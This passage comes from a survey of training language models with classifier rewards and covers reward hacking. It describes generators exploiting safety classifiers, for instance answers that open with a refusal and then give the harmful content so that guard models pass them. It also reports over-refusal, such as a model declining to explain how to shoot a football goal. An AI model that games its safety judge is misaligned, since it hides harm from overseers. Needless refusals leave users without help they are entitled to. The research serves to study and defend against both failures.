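The difference between PPO and NLPO is tiny here, though the paper reports that NLPO did better over its whole set of tasks, including in human evaluations. Removing the KL penalty had a far larger effect than changing the algorithm. It more than tripled the gain in the sentiment score and raised perplexity by about a quarter. Selecting by classifier score alone would therefore favor the generators trained without the penalty. NLPO's restriction on tokens did not replace the penalty, perhaps because the copy that sets the restriction follows the generator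 as it drifts.

### Toxicity under a second classifier

*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) addressed a known fault of toxicity classifiers, which can learn to treat a mention of Muslims, Jews or Black people as toxic because comments that mention these groups are often attacks on them. A generator trained with rewards from such a classifier would learn to avoid writing about these groups.

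To remedy this, they trained the reward classifier, a version of BERT, on six tasks at once, using 1.8 million comments published by Jigsaw. Two tasks were to detect toxicity and name its type. The other four were to identify any gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation mentioned in the comment. A classifier trained to recognise groups separately from toxicity should be less likely to confuse the two. Its F1 score for toxicity rose from 0.766 with the toxicity task alone to 0.894 with all six, mostly because it caught 90% of toxic comments instead of 71%. They didn't train a generator with the toxicity-only classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra tasks improved the generated text.

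The generator was a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which learned with PPO's clipped updates and a greedy baseline instead of a critic.

Faal and colleagues adjusted the KL penalty during training, following Ziegler and colleagues. After each batch, the program compares the measured KL divergence with a target, here 18, and changes the penalty weight β:

β<sub>new</sub> = β(1 + 0.1e), where e = KL/18 − 1, limited to the range from −0.1 to 0.1

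β rises by up to 1% if the generator has drifted past the target distance and falls by up to 1% if it has stayed closer, so the developer chooses the distance instead of β. A target of 18 is generous for continuations of at most 20 tokens. At that distance, the generator would typically give each token it writes about 2.5 times the reference model's probability, and the whole continuation about 66 million times.

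For testing, the generator wrote 20 continuations for each of 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored their toxicity. The table gives the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. "Further training on non-toxic text" is the best of the other methods tested.

| Generator | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 70.0 | 23.4 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 45.4 | 13.9 |
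| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 0.5 |

On prompts that mention a gender, a race or a religion, the rate fell from 37–52% to 2–3%. Perplexity stayed close to the original model's on most of these prompts, but it rose from 71 to 95 on prompts about religion, which suggests that fluency was harder to preserve there.

When Faal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the generator began repeating itself. One continuation turned into the fragment "cour" over and over, and another repeated "with the relationship". Faal and colleagues give only five examples and no scores. The examples agree with the higher perplexity that Ramamurthy and colleagues measured, and they look considerably worse.

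This evaluation is better than SENSEI's because Perspective is a different model from the reward classifier. But Jigsaw built Perspective and also published the comments used to train the reward classifier, so the two models could easily share mistakes. The fall from 70% to 4% is so large that some of it is very probably real, but no people rated the text, so the size of the improvement for a human reader is unknown.

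In *Dr. Post-Training*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with PPO on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They used the hate-speech classifier LFTW R4 Target for the reward and a classifier from a different source, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, to evaluate the output.

The paper is mainly about which training texts to learn from. Ordinary PPO averages the updates from all the texts in a batch. Hu and colleagues first estimate the direction that would raise the expected reward, using either the same batch or fresh texts for held-out prompts. They then discard any text's update that points the other way. In their preferred version, they select texts separately for each layer of the network, so a text may train some layers and not others.

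This method reached standard PPO's step-80 reward about five times sooner, and its final toxicity was roughly a tenth of standard PPO's. A simpler version that selected whole texts ended at a similar level but took longer. The choice of target direction mattered a great deal, because with PPO's own training loss as the target instead of the expected reward, the early advantage disappeared by the end of training.

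The main classifier used for evaluation is an odd choice because it is for Danish and the prompts are in English, so its scores alone would be weak evidence. The gains also held under three other toxicity classifiers, which is more convincing. This suggests that a generator can lower its toxicity score on the reward classifier in a way that also lowers its scores on several unrelated classifiers. The result doesn't show that people would see a tenfold difference, and the experiment compares ways of running PPO with each other, not with a generator trained without reinforcement learning.

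### Rules for a dialogue agent

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a dialogue agent built on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The rules forbid toxic language such as threats and insults, but also other behavior such as giving medical advice and pretending to be human.

People judged Sparrow in two ways. In some conversations they chose the best of several replies, and these choices trained a preference model. In others they tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a given rule, and raters then judged whether they had succeeded. Those ratings trained a classifier that reads a dialogue together with a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. Asking raters about one rule at a time is more precise than asking whether a reply was harmful, and the classifier's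 output can be traced to a particular rule.

The reward combined the preference score with the rule classifier's estimates. The researchers trained Sparrow with A2C, the synchronous actor-critic method described earlier, rather than PPO. They froze the first 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers so that the policy, the critic and the reward models could share them, which saved memory. A KL penalty kept Sparrow near its starting point.

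Sparrow broke a rule in 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it do so. The starting model, which was guided only by a prompt, broke rules about three times as often. Users also preferred Sparrow's replies more often, so it did not become safer just by being unhelpful. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement, since Sparrow also wrote several candidate replies and used the reward models to pick one. Following the rules did not remove social bias, which the rules addressed only where it appeared within a single conversation.

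This is among the strongest evidence from the period because people were actively looking for failures. RealToxicityPrompts, by contrast, uses a fixed set of prompts taken from the web. An 8% failure rate against determined testers is therefore not comparable to a 4% rate on fixed prompts, and the system with the 8% rate may well be safer.

### Harmful requests and needless refusals

Sparrow's preference model rewarded useful replies alongside the rule classifier. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, show what happens without such a counterweight. Their method, TARS, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in writing before it answers. The safety reward comes from the Moderation API, a service that scores text for categories such as hate and violence. If m is the highest of these scores for the answer, the reward is

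r = 1 if m < 0.1, and 1 − m otherwise

Refusals get the full reward, and so do irrelevant or empty answers. When the researchers trained only on harmful prompts, the reward soon reached its ceiling and the responses became much shorter. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, the model raised concerns about injuries and declined to explain, because the reward did not penalize refusals.

TARS therefore mixes in harmless prompts and scores the responses to them with a different reward, the output of a general preference model passed through the logistic function. Half of the harmless prompts are ordinary requests, and the other half only sound dangerous, such as a request for help with a clearly labelled parody account. Because a refusal now scores well on harmful prompts but badly on harmless ones, the generator has to tell them apart. The reward is zero if the reasoning and the answer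 are not in the required format.

Before reinforcement learning, the model briefly learns to imitate about 3,600 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Kim and colleagues kept this stage short because longer imitation made the model's responses less varied, which left fewer alternatives for reinforcement learning to choose from. The optimiser is GRPO, which samples eight responses per prompt and uses no critic.

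The model was tested on 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with four kinds of attack that try to get round a model's safety training. HarmBench's classifier labeled each response as harmful or harmless. A comparison model had the same starting point but was then trained by imitating more of DeepSeek-R1's responses instead of by reinforcement learning. In both kinds of training, half of the prompts were harmful.

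| Attack | TARS, harmless responses | Imitation only, harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR: another language model rewrites the request | 94.5% | 73.0% |
| GCG: a computed string of characters follows the request | 92.8% | 82.7% |

These figures cover only responses in which the model finished its reasoning properly. PAIR almost never prevented this, but GCG did in 31% of TARS's responses and 8% of the other model's. Of the responses with unfinished reasoning, 83.8% of TARS's and 78.9% of the other model's were harmless. Across all GCG responses, about 90% of TARS's and 82% of the other model's were harmless, so TARS's lead is somewhat smaller than in the table.

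The researchers measured needless refusals with the safe half of XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful. Increasing the share of harmful training prompts from 10% to 90% made TARS safer, but it also refused more of these questions. At a given level of safety, it refused fewer of them than models trained by imitation, by learning from ranked pairs of answers, or by the same reinforcement learning without written reasoning. It also balanced safety and needless refusals better than Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. Adding the harmless prompts that sound dangerous reduced refusals with little loss of safety.

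XSTest measures whether a model refuses, so a bad answer can still count as a success. For example, after training with harmless prompts, the model explained at length how to score in football, and its advice included aiming for the top of the crossbar.

TARS differs from the GPT-2 experiments more in its reward than in the role of its classifier. It still uses one score for harm, but adds a second reward that limits what the generator can gain by exploiting that score. This requires the developer to know in advance which training prompts are harmful, since the wrong reward on a prompt would teach the wrong response.

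### Who judged the results

In the table, "yes" means that the people or classifier judging the text had no part in the reward. A separate classifier is a weaker check than people because classifiers trained on similar comments tend to make similar mistakes. Perspective counts as partly independent of the reward in Faal and colleagues' work because Jigsaw was involved in both.

| Work | Reward | Optimiser | Evaluator | Main effect | Independent? |
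|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, mock task | Review sentiment classifier | PPO | The same classifier | 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices nearly match direct training | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Classifier of norms | Weighted word loss | Crowd workers | Non-normative text down by 8 to 36 points | Yes |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues | Film review sentiment classifier | PPO and NLPO | The same classifier | Score up from 0.49 to 0.60 and 0.61 | No |
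| Liu and colleagues (SENSEI) | Classifier for each value | Actor-critic | The same classifier, and people | Over 90% accepted; people saw a small gain | No for the classifier, yes for people |
| Faal and colleagues | Classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments | PPO without a critic | Perspective | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation down from 70% to 4% | Partly |
| Glaese and colleagues (Sparrow) | Rule classifier and preference model | A2C | People trying to cause failures | Rules broken in 8% of conversations, about a third of the earlier rate | Yes |
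| Kim and colleagues (TARS) | Moderation API and preference model | GRPO | HarmBench classifier; a separate refusal grader | Fewer harmful answers at a given rate of refusal | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Hate-speech classifier | PPO with selected updates | Four other classifiers | Toxicity about a tenth of standard PPO's on the main judge | Yes |

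## How generators exploit classifier errors, and what limits it

In Peng and colleagues' science-fiction sentences, the share the classifier flagged fell more than twice as much as the share crowd workers flagged. A gap like this can indicate over-optimisation, which is continuing to train after higher classifier rewards stop corresponding to better text by an independent standard.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

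A classifier's test accuracy measures how often it is right about texts written by people or by an untrained generator. If the classifier overrates a kind of text that makes up one in ten thousand of these, its accuracy hardly drops. But reinforcement learning trains the generator to produce every kind of text that scores well more often, including the kinds the classifier overrates.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest that the root cause is that a reward combines the many qualities people judge a text by, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number. Very different texts can therefore get the same score. If a valid proof and a fabricated one score equally well, the generator will tend towards whichever is easier to write. Strong optimisation also moves the generator towards texts that were rare in the reward model's training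 data, where superficial features such as length or a deferential tone can dominate the score. Reward models can also give high scores to meaningless text.

Gans gives an example with three possible outputs, A, B and C, in which the reward looks reliable but is misleading. The reward again mixes true acceptability q with a spurious feature s, here as 0.6q + 0.4s. Gans leaves the outputs abstract, but in the Amy example A could be the offer of a lift, B the suggestion of a taxi, and C a string of warm phrases that offers no help.

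| Output | Reference probability | True acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Over the reference model's texts, the correlation between reward and true acceptability is 0.88. The reward correctly ranks A above B, and these two make up 98% of the output, but it wrongly ranks C first, which is its only error.

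Gans works out the starting point and the limit as β, the weight of the KL penalty, approaches zero. The rows in between come from applying the formula for the optimal generator to his numbers.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of C | KL from the reference model | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
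| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.614 | 0.857 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The average reward rises in every row. True acceptability rises at first because training mostly replaces B with A. It peaks at about 0.86 near β = 0.035 and falls below its starting value once β is less than about 0.008. A developer who watched only the reward would miss this decline.

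C's reward is only 0.02 higher than A's, so weak optimization barely favors C. At β = 0.1, the odds of C over A grow by a factor of 1.2, but at β = 0.005 they grow by a factor of 55. The table also shows that an average can hide a growing problem. At β = 0.02, average true acceptability is still far above its starting value, although the generator already writes C five times as often as before.

These figures describe the exact optimum, and a real generator can reach it only if it samples C during training. With eight samples per prompt, about 15% of prompts would produce C at least once, which is enough. If C had a probability of one in a million, most training runs would never sample it.

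### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised generators against each proxy, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. As a generator moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

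They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial generator. Two simple curves fitted the change in the gold score:

- Best-of-n selection: d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Best-of-n selection leaves the generator unchanged, samples n answers to each prompt, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both formulas, a measures how fast the gold score improves at first, and b measures how fast exploitation of the proxy reduces that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, reinforcement learning would do best at a KL divergence of about 7 and lose the whole gain by about 55.

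The curves are mainly useful for describing the general shape, since a and b differ between reward models and a developer can't know them without a gold standard. The gold standard here was also a learned model with its own errors. The curves also give only the total gap between two scores, without showing which mistakes produced it. More recent experiments examine the mistakes directly.

### Where the remaining harm sits

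Jev is a commercial safety judge that answers a fixed yes-or-no question with a probability, much like a guard classifier. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) asked it whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society, and used its answers to train language models.

A verdict counts as confident if Jev gives it a probability of at least 0.93. This was the lowest threshold at which 95% of the confident verdicts on 100 calibration examples were right. Some systems use such a threshold to accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge. Nobody then checks a harmful response that Jev confidently passes as safe, so a generator could learn to write more of them.

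Jev has such a weakness before any training. It confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people labelled harmful, or 11.2%. It did not confidently flag any harmless responses. A newer version of Jev confidently passed 29 harmful ones.

Lee and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 steps with GRPO, which uses no critic. On harmful prompts, the main reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. On other prompts, it was one minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal. Some runs also rewarded helpfulness on these other prompts, as rated by Jev.

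A separate guard model, Qwen3Guard, decided which responses counted as harmful and had no part in the reward. From its labels, Lee and colleagues calculated two quantities:

- **The share of passed harm** is the fraction of harmful responses that Jev confidently passes.
- **The amount of passed harm** is the number of such responses divided by all responses to harmful prompts.

The share of harmful responses that a classifier misses can rise while the number it misses falls. In the first 50 steps of one Llama run, Qwen3Guard labelled 103 of every 1,000 responses to harmful prompts as harmful, and Jev confidently passed about 15 of those. In the second half of training, Qwen3Guard labelled 30 of every 1,000 as harmful, and Jev confidently passed about 5. Training removed the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed, so the share of harmful responses that Jev passed rose from 14%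 to 18%, even though these missed responses fell from 1.5% to 0.5% of all responses to harmful prompts.

This was the usual result when the reward was Jev's probability. The amount fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. The share rose in nine. According to a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, the amount fell in ten of the 11 runs.

The table shows six of the Llama runs, with Qwen3Guard as the reference. The last column gives the fraction of 300 harmful HarmBench requests that produced a harmful answer at the end of training, according to HarmBench's own classifier. That fraction was 0.287 before training.

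| Reward on harmful prompts | Share of passed harm | Amount of passed harm | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.040 |
| Probability, run 2 | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 0.153 |
| Probability, with helpfulness on other prompts, run 1 | 16.1% → 15.2% | 1.25% → 0.47% | 0.017 |
| Probability, with helpfulness on other prompts, run 2 | 10.9% → 27.8% | 1.43% → 0.47% | 0.033 |
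| Hard label, run 1 | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 0.163 |
| Hard label, run 2 | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 0.167 |

The lowest HarmBench rates, 0.017 and 0.033, came from the runs that also rewarded helpfulness. They also avoided most of the damage to ordinary answers. In paired comparisons by a language model, the original Llama beat both generators trained without the helpfulness reward and lost to both trained with it. On Qwen, generators trained with the helpfulness reward still lost to the original model, but by less than those trained without it.

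The final HarmBench figures depend a lot on when training stops. The second run with the plain probability reward scored 0.013 after 200 steps and 0.153 after 300, so a developer should test several checkpoints from a run before choosing one.

### When the amount of passed harm grows

When the reward was the hard label, passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, both significant increases. This meets the study's criterion for "escape", in which training moves more harm into the region that Jev confidently passes. Attack success on HarmBench still fell from 0.287 to about 0.165, so the escape would have been missed using HarmBench alone. Lee and colleagues developed the criterion from these experiments, so testing it on other judges and generators would be fairer.

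Hard labels gave GRPO little to learn from, because all eight responses to a harmful prompt got the same score 92% of the time, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. Lee and colleagues add that the remaining groups gave an oversized signal, because their rewards had a standard deviation of 0.41 instead of 0.06. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this difference. The lack of signal can explain why harm fell less than with the probability reward, but not why the harm that Jev confidently passed became more common.

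The increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, and gpt-oss's assessments showed no significant change there. Lee and colleagues did not try the hard label on Qwen. On present evidence, the probability is the safer reward, but its advantage might be specific to this generator.

A probability reward can fail too. When WildGuard, an open guard classifier, replaced Jev as the reward source, the rate of harmful responses detected by Qwen3Guard fell from about 10% to 0.5%. But the rate of harmful responses that were confidently passed, as judged by gpt-oss, rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. Only the first increase was significant. Most of the responses behind that increase began with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of these 310 responses unsafe.

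This is the clearest case of exploitation in the study because the trick is easy to recognise. Ordinary responses that open with a refusal are usually harmless, so a classifier can rely on the opening and still be accurate on test data. Qwen3Guard also failed to detect the trick, so anyone using it as the only independent evaluator would have concluded that training had made the generator almost perfectly safe.

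### How far to trust the reference judges

Two annotators checked 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs, which used the probability reward and a stronger KL penalty than the runs in the table. Among 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had marked as unsafe or controversial, the final human label was "harmful" for only eight (13.3%, 95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). Among the 18 that Qwen3Guard had marked as clearly unsafe, two had a final label of "harmful".

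Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference judges overestimate confidently passed harm by a factor of seven to nine, so the amounts in the table are probably much too high. The direction of change could still be right if the judges overestimate equally at the start and end of training, but the annotators saw only late responses, so the audit can't confirm this. The audit also did not cover the hard-label runs or the runs with WildGuard, where passed harm appeared to grow.

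The annotators often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.21, where 0 is chance. They never both labelled a confidently passed response as harmful. The final label followed one designated annotator, and counting a response as harmful if either annotator said so raises the figure from 13.3% to 33.3%. Many of Jev's confident misses may therefore be texts on which people would also disagree, and the labels don't establish that these are errors.

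### Combining several classifiers

If different classifiers make different mistakes, a text that fools one of them should score poorly with the others. Averaging their scores then reduces the reward for exploiting any single one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out when this helps. Suppose each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ on average. The variance of the averaged error is

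v = σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Averaging five judges whose errors are uncorrelated reduces the variance to 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6σ², and adding more such judges cannot bring it below 0.5σ², because averaging does not remove the error that all judges share.

They then ask how badly this error can mislead best-of-K selection. If the averaged errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance v, the score of the selected text exceeds its true quality by at most

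√(2v log K)

on average, leaving aside any constant error that applies to all answers to the prompt. With σ = 0.1 and 32 candidates, the limit is 0.26 for a single judge, 0.20 for five judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.12 for five independent ones. More candidates raise the limit slowly, but it never stops growing.

In practice, judges' errors are far from independent. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, and WildGuard missed 16, when each could refer the same number of responses to a stronger judge. If errors were independent, Lee and colleagues would have expected Llama Guard 3 to miss about three of the 30. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

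Some methods subtract a penalty when judges disagree, but disagreement reveals only the errors that averaging already reduces. If three judges give a meaningless string of kind words 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, they agree closely and are all wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can rule out such a shared error. Raising a text's true quality by some amount and lowering every judge's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged, so the same scores could come from a good text or from a shared overestimate.

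Detecting an error shared by every classifier in an ensemble takes outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer. An outside judge also makes errors, so when it disagrees with the whole ensemble, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Two judges with independent errors would solve this, but good ones are hard to find where no exact answer exists. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Judging morality or toxicity is more like judging responses to open-ended prompts than judging mathematics.

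The main experiment used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, with an exact check of the answers as the true standard. Compared with the average single reward model, averaging the scores of all five raised the fraction of correct selections by 0.028 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058) and reduced the overstatement of quality by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139). More elaborate combinations, such as taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement or weighting models by their errors, were no better than the plain average at choosing correct answers.

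The ensemble was therefore much better at preventing inflated scores than at finding good answers. The small gain in correct answers is weak evidence about its value elsewhere, because the generator had only 360 million parameters and solved 3% of the problems. The experiment also left the generator unchanged. Under reinforcement learning, the generator adapts to the combined score over many updates. Afrin and Shihab's limits apply only if the judges' errors stay equally well behaved during those updates, and exploitation tends to break that assumption.

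### Updating the reward model during training

As the generator changes, a developer can have people label its new output and retrain the classifier, but doing this repeatedly is slow and expensive. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method, R2M, that needs no new labels, in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*.

R2M gives the reward model access to the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Huang and colleagues found that these states tend to be more similar for two answers with the same human preference label than for two with different labels. An added attention layer extracts relevant information from the generator's states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the text. The reward model relies mostly on its own representation at first and gives the generator's states more weight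 as training goes on.

After each update of the generator, R2M also updates the reward model:

1. The reward model scores a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, with the highest-scoring one as the winner.
3. The added layer and the final scoring layer learn from this pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, which keeps the cost low.
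4. An extra term in the loss spreads the scores within the group further apart, because answers become more alike late in training and would otherwise get nearly equal scores.

Adding R2M to RLOO, the leave-one-out method, raised the win rate on the dialogue benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by between 5.2% and 8.0%. The gain was between 2.9% and 6.1% after correcting for answer length, which suggests that longer answers account for part of the improvement. On summaries of online posts, the win rate rose by 6.3%.

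The weakness is that the preference pairs come from the reward model's own scores. In Gans's example, a group containing A, B and C would make C the winner and B the loser, and the update would train the reward model to favour C over B even more strongly. The extra term would then widen the gap. Access to the hidden states might correct some mistakes, but the labels contain no evidence that the reward model is wrong about C.

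Huang and colleagues also prove that their upper limit on the reward model's misalignment is lower with R2M than without it, provided the hidden states carry useful information, though the actual misalignment may not be lower. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that a generator and a reward model that adapt to each other can come to share blind spots instead of removing them. New human labels, even a few per round, would guard against this better than any amount of relabelling by the reward model itself.

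### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A classifier that takes little compute can handle the clear cases and leave the uncertain ones to a more capable model. Lee and colleagues tested this during training. When Jev's confidence was below 0.93, the language model gpt-4o-mini labelled the response harmful or harmless, and that label replaced Jev's probability in the reward. This threshold would refer 19.4% of the labelled test responses to gpt-4o-mini.

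Among the audited responses on which Jev was uncertain, the stronger judge, gpt-4o-mini, flagged seven of the nine that the final human label marked harmful, but also 58.1% of the harmless ones. Training on these verdicts encourages a generator to refuse whenever a topic seems risky, and the Llama generators did refuse more often. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, the refusal rate was 0.29 before training, 0.26 and 0.16 after training on Jev's probability alone, and 0.50 and 0.39 after training with delegation to gpt-4o-mini.

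Delegation brought no clear gain in safety to offset this. On Llama, the HarmBench rates were 0.023 and 0.097 with delegation and 0.040 and 0.153 without it, with overlapping intervals. One of the two Qwen generators ended at 0.237, almost unchanged from 0.240 before training.

A better judge would reduce the needless refusals. The newer model gpt-5.6-sol flagged eight of the nine harmful responses and only 25.8% of the harmless ones. Delegation still can't catch the errors most useful to the generator, because Jev never refers a case it is confident about. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduces Jev's confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful responses, but the stronger judge then handles 63% of all responses, which removes most of the saving.

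The audit found ten confidently passed responses with a final label of "harmful", and even a full check by the stronger judge would have missed them. Lee and colleagues showed them to gpt-4o-mini, which flagged none, and to gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5.5, which each flagged the same one. Ten is a small sample, and the annotators had not agreed on any of these responses, so the stronger models' verdicts on some of them may be defensible. But the result gives no reason to expect a more capable judge to catch what a cheaper one confidently passes.

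Lee and colleagues recommend using language-model judges to monitor training but not as part of the reward. Keeping them out of the reward also leaves the judges available as independent evaluators.

### Rewarding distance from the threshold

Many deployed systems run a classifier on the finished answer and show the user a refusal if the classifier flags it as unsafe. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that the generator should avoid answers on which the filter is unsure. They warn that training a generator merely to get past the filter can produce answers just below the cut-off, where the filter makes most of its mistakes. The risk is greater when the reward is a hard label than when it is a probability, because a hard label gives no extra reward for answers further below the cut-off.

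Their method, Boundary Guidance, uses the reward

R = u + |t − 0.5|

where t is the filter's probability that the answer is unsafe and u is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model. The second term is largest when t is close to 0 or 1. It gives an obviously harmful answer as much reward as an obviously harmless one, as these invented cases show:

| Answer | t | Ordinary safety reward, 1 − t | Distance from 0.5 | Shown with a filter | Shown without a filter |
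|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 | The answer | The answer |
| Harmless but borderline | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | A refusal | The answer |
| Clearly harmful | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | A refusal | The harmful answer |
| Harmful, but the filter is fooled | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.47 | The harmful answer | The harmful answer |

The equal reward makes sense with a filter, because the filter catches a clearly harmful answer more easily than a disguised version with a score of 0.45, and the user never sees it. Without a filter, the same reward could teach a generator to write openly harmful text that would reach the user. Boundary Guidance is therefore a way to train a generator that runs with a filter, and it would be dangerous for training one that runs alone.

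Ball and Haupt support the reward with a short proof. Suppose that the usefulness of showing an answer never increases as t rises, that the usefulness of blocking it never decreases, and that the two are equal at the threshold. The filter shows the answer below the threshold and blocks it above, so usefulness never decreases as t moves away from the threshold in either direction. Usefulness is therefore lowest at the threshold.

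The proof treats the generator as fixed, but training changes it. If the generator learns to write harmful answers that get very low scores, a low t no longer means that an answer is safe, and the first assumption can fail.

Ball and Haupt trained four models with GRPO, using Llama Guard 2 as the filter. The training data mixed ordinary instructions, harmful questions and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. They compared each trained model with the original model behind the same filter. GPT-4.1 rated the output of the whole system, and a blocked answer counted as completely harmless and completely unhelpful.

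| Model | Harmfulness | Change in helpfulness | Jailbreak answers with t below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.27 → 0.17 | +0.13 | 80% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.19 → 0.04 | +0.03 | 87% → 97% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.07 → 0.04 | +0.03 | 93% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 → 0.03 | −0.05 | 92% → 100% |

Harmfulness fell for every model. Helpfulness rose significantly for the smallest Qwen model and for Gemma. It fell for the largest model, but not significantly. The last column shows that training moved answers away from the threshold, as intended.

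Training on the distance term alone worked about as well for the three larger models. The smallest learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness fell by a third. Refusing is an easy way to get a score near zero, so a small model may need the helpfulness term to keep answering. Weaker filters caused a similar problem for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

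Training that relies too heavily on the filter can make a system more harmful. In another variant of the reward, Ball and Haupt used a classifier to identify unsafe prompts and rewarded the most unsafe-looking answers to them, expecting the filter to block these easily. The generators refused less often and wrote more explicit harmful answers, and the filter did not catch them all. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models, and helpfulness fell for all four because the filter blocked more answers. The ordinary version is less risky because it also rewards plain refusals, but it still gives generators an incentive to write unsafe-looking answers.

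The most serious weakness of Boundary Guidance, shown in the last row of the table of invented cases, is that it rewards a harmful answer the filter confidently passes more than a clearly harmless one. It therefore offers no protection against the errors that Lee and colleagues measured and could make them more common. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this and rely on GPT-4.1 to detect such answers, but the judges in the Jev study shared so many confident misses that this is a weak safeguard without a human check. Ball and Haupt also leave open what happens if a developer replaces the filter after training, when the generator has learned to write clear cases for the old one.

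## Why matching human labels is not matching human values

If a classifier labelled every possible text exactly as its annotators would have, a generator would have no classifier errors to exploit. But it would still learn the judgements of particular people, who answered a particular question with the information they had, and those judgements can differ from what people value.

### Whose norms the labels record

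Peng and colleagues describe Gallant as an exemplary child in Western society when the comic strip appeared. They define norms as the standards of a particular group, so breaking one is not necessarily immoral. A classifier that reproduced the strip's labels perfectly would match the manners that one magazine taught, which could be wrong for another society or decade. Frazier and colleagues also applied their own norms when they removed some exceptionally anachronistic and misogynistic sentences from the *Plotto* collection before using it.

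The classifier transferred well to plot summaries about aliens and spaceships, so many of the norms it learned are not specific to the magazine. But this is a weak test of whether those norms hold in other cultures, because the crowd workers who judged the summaries were reading English stories for an American research group.

### Toxicity labels and African American English

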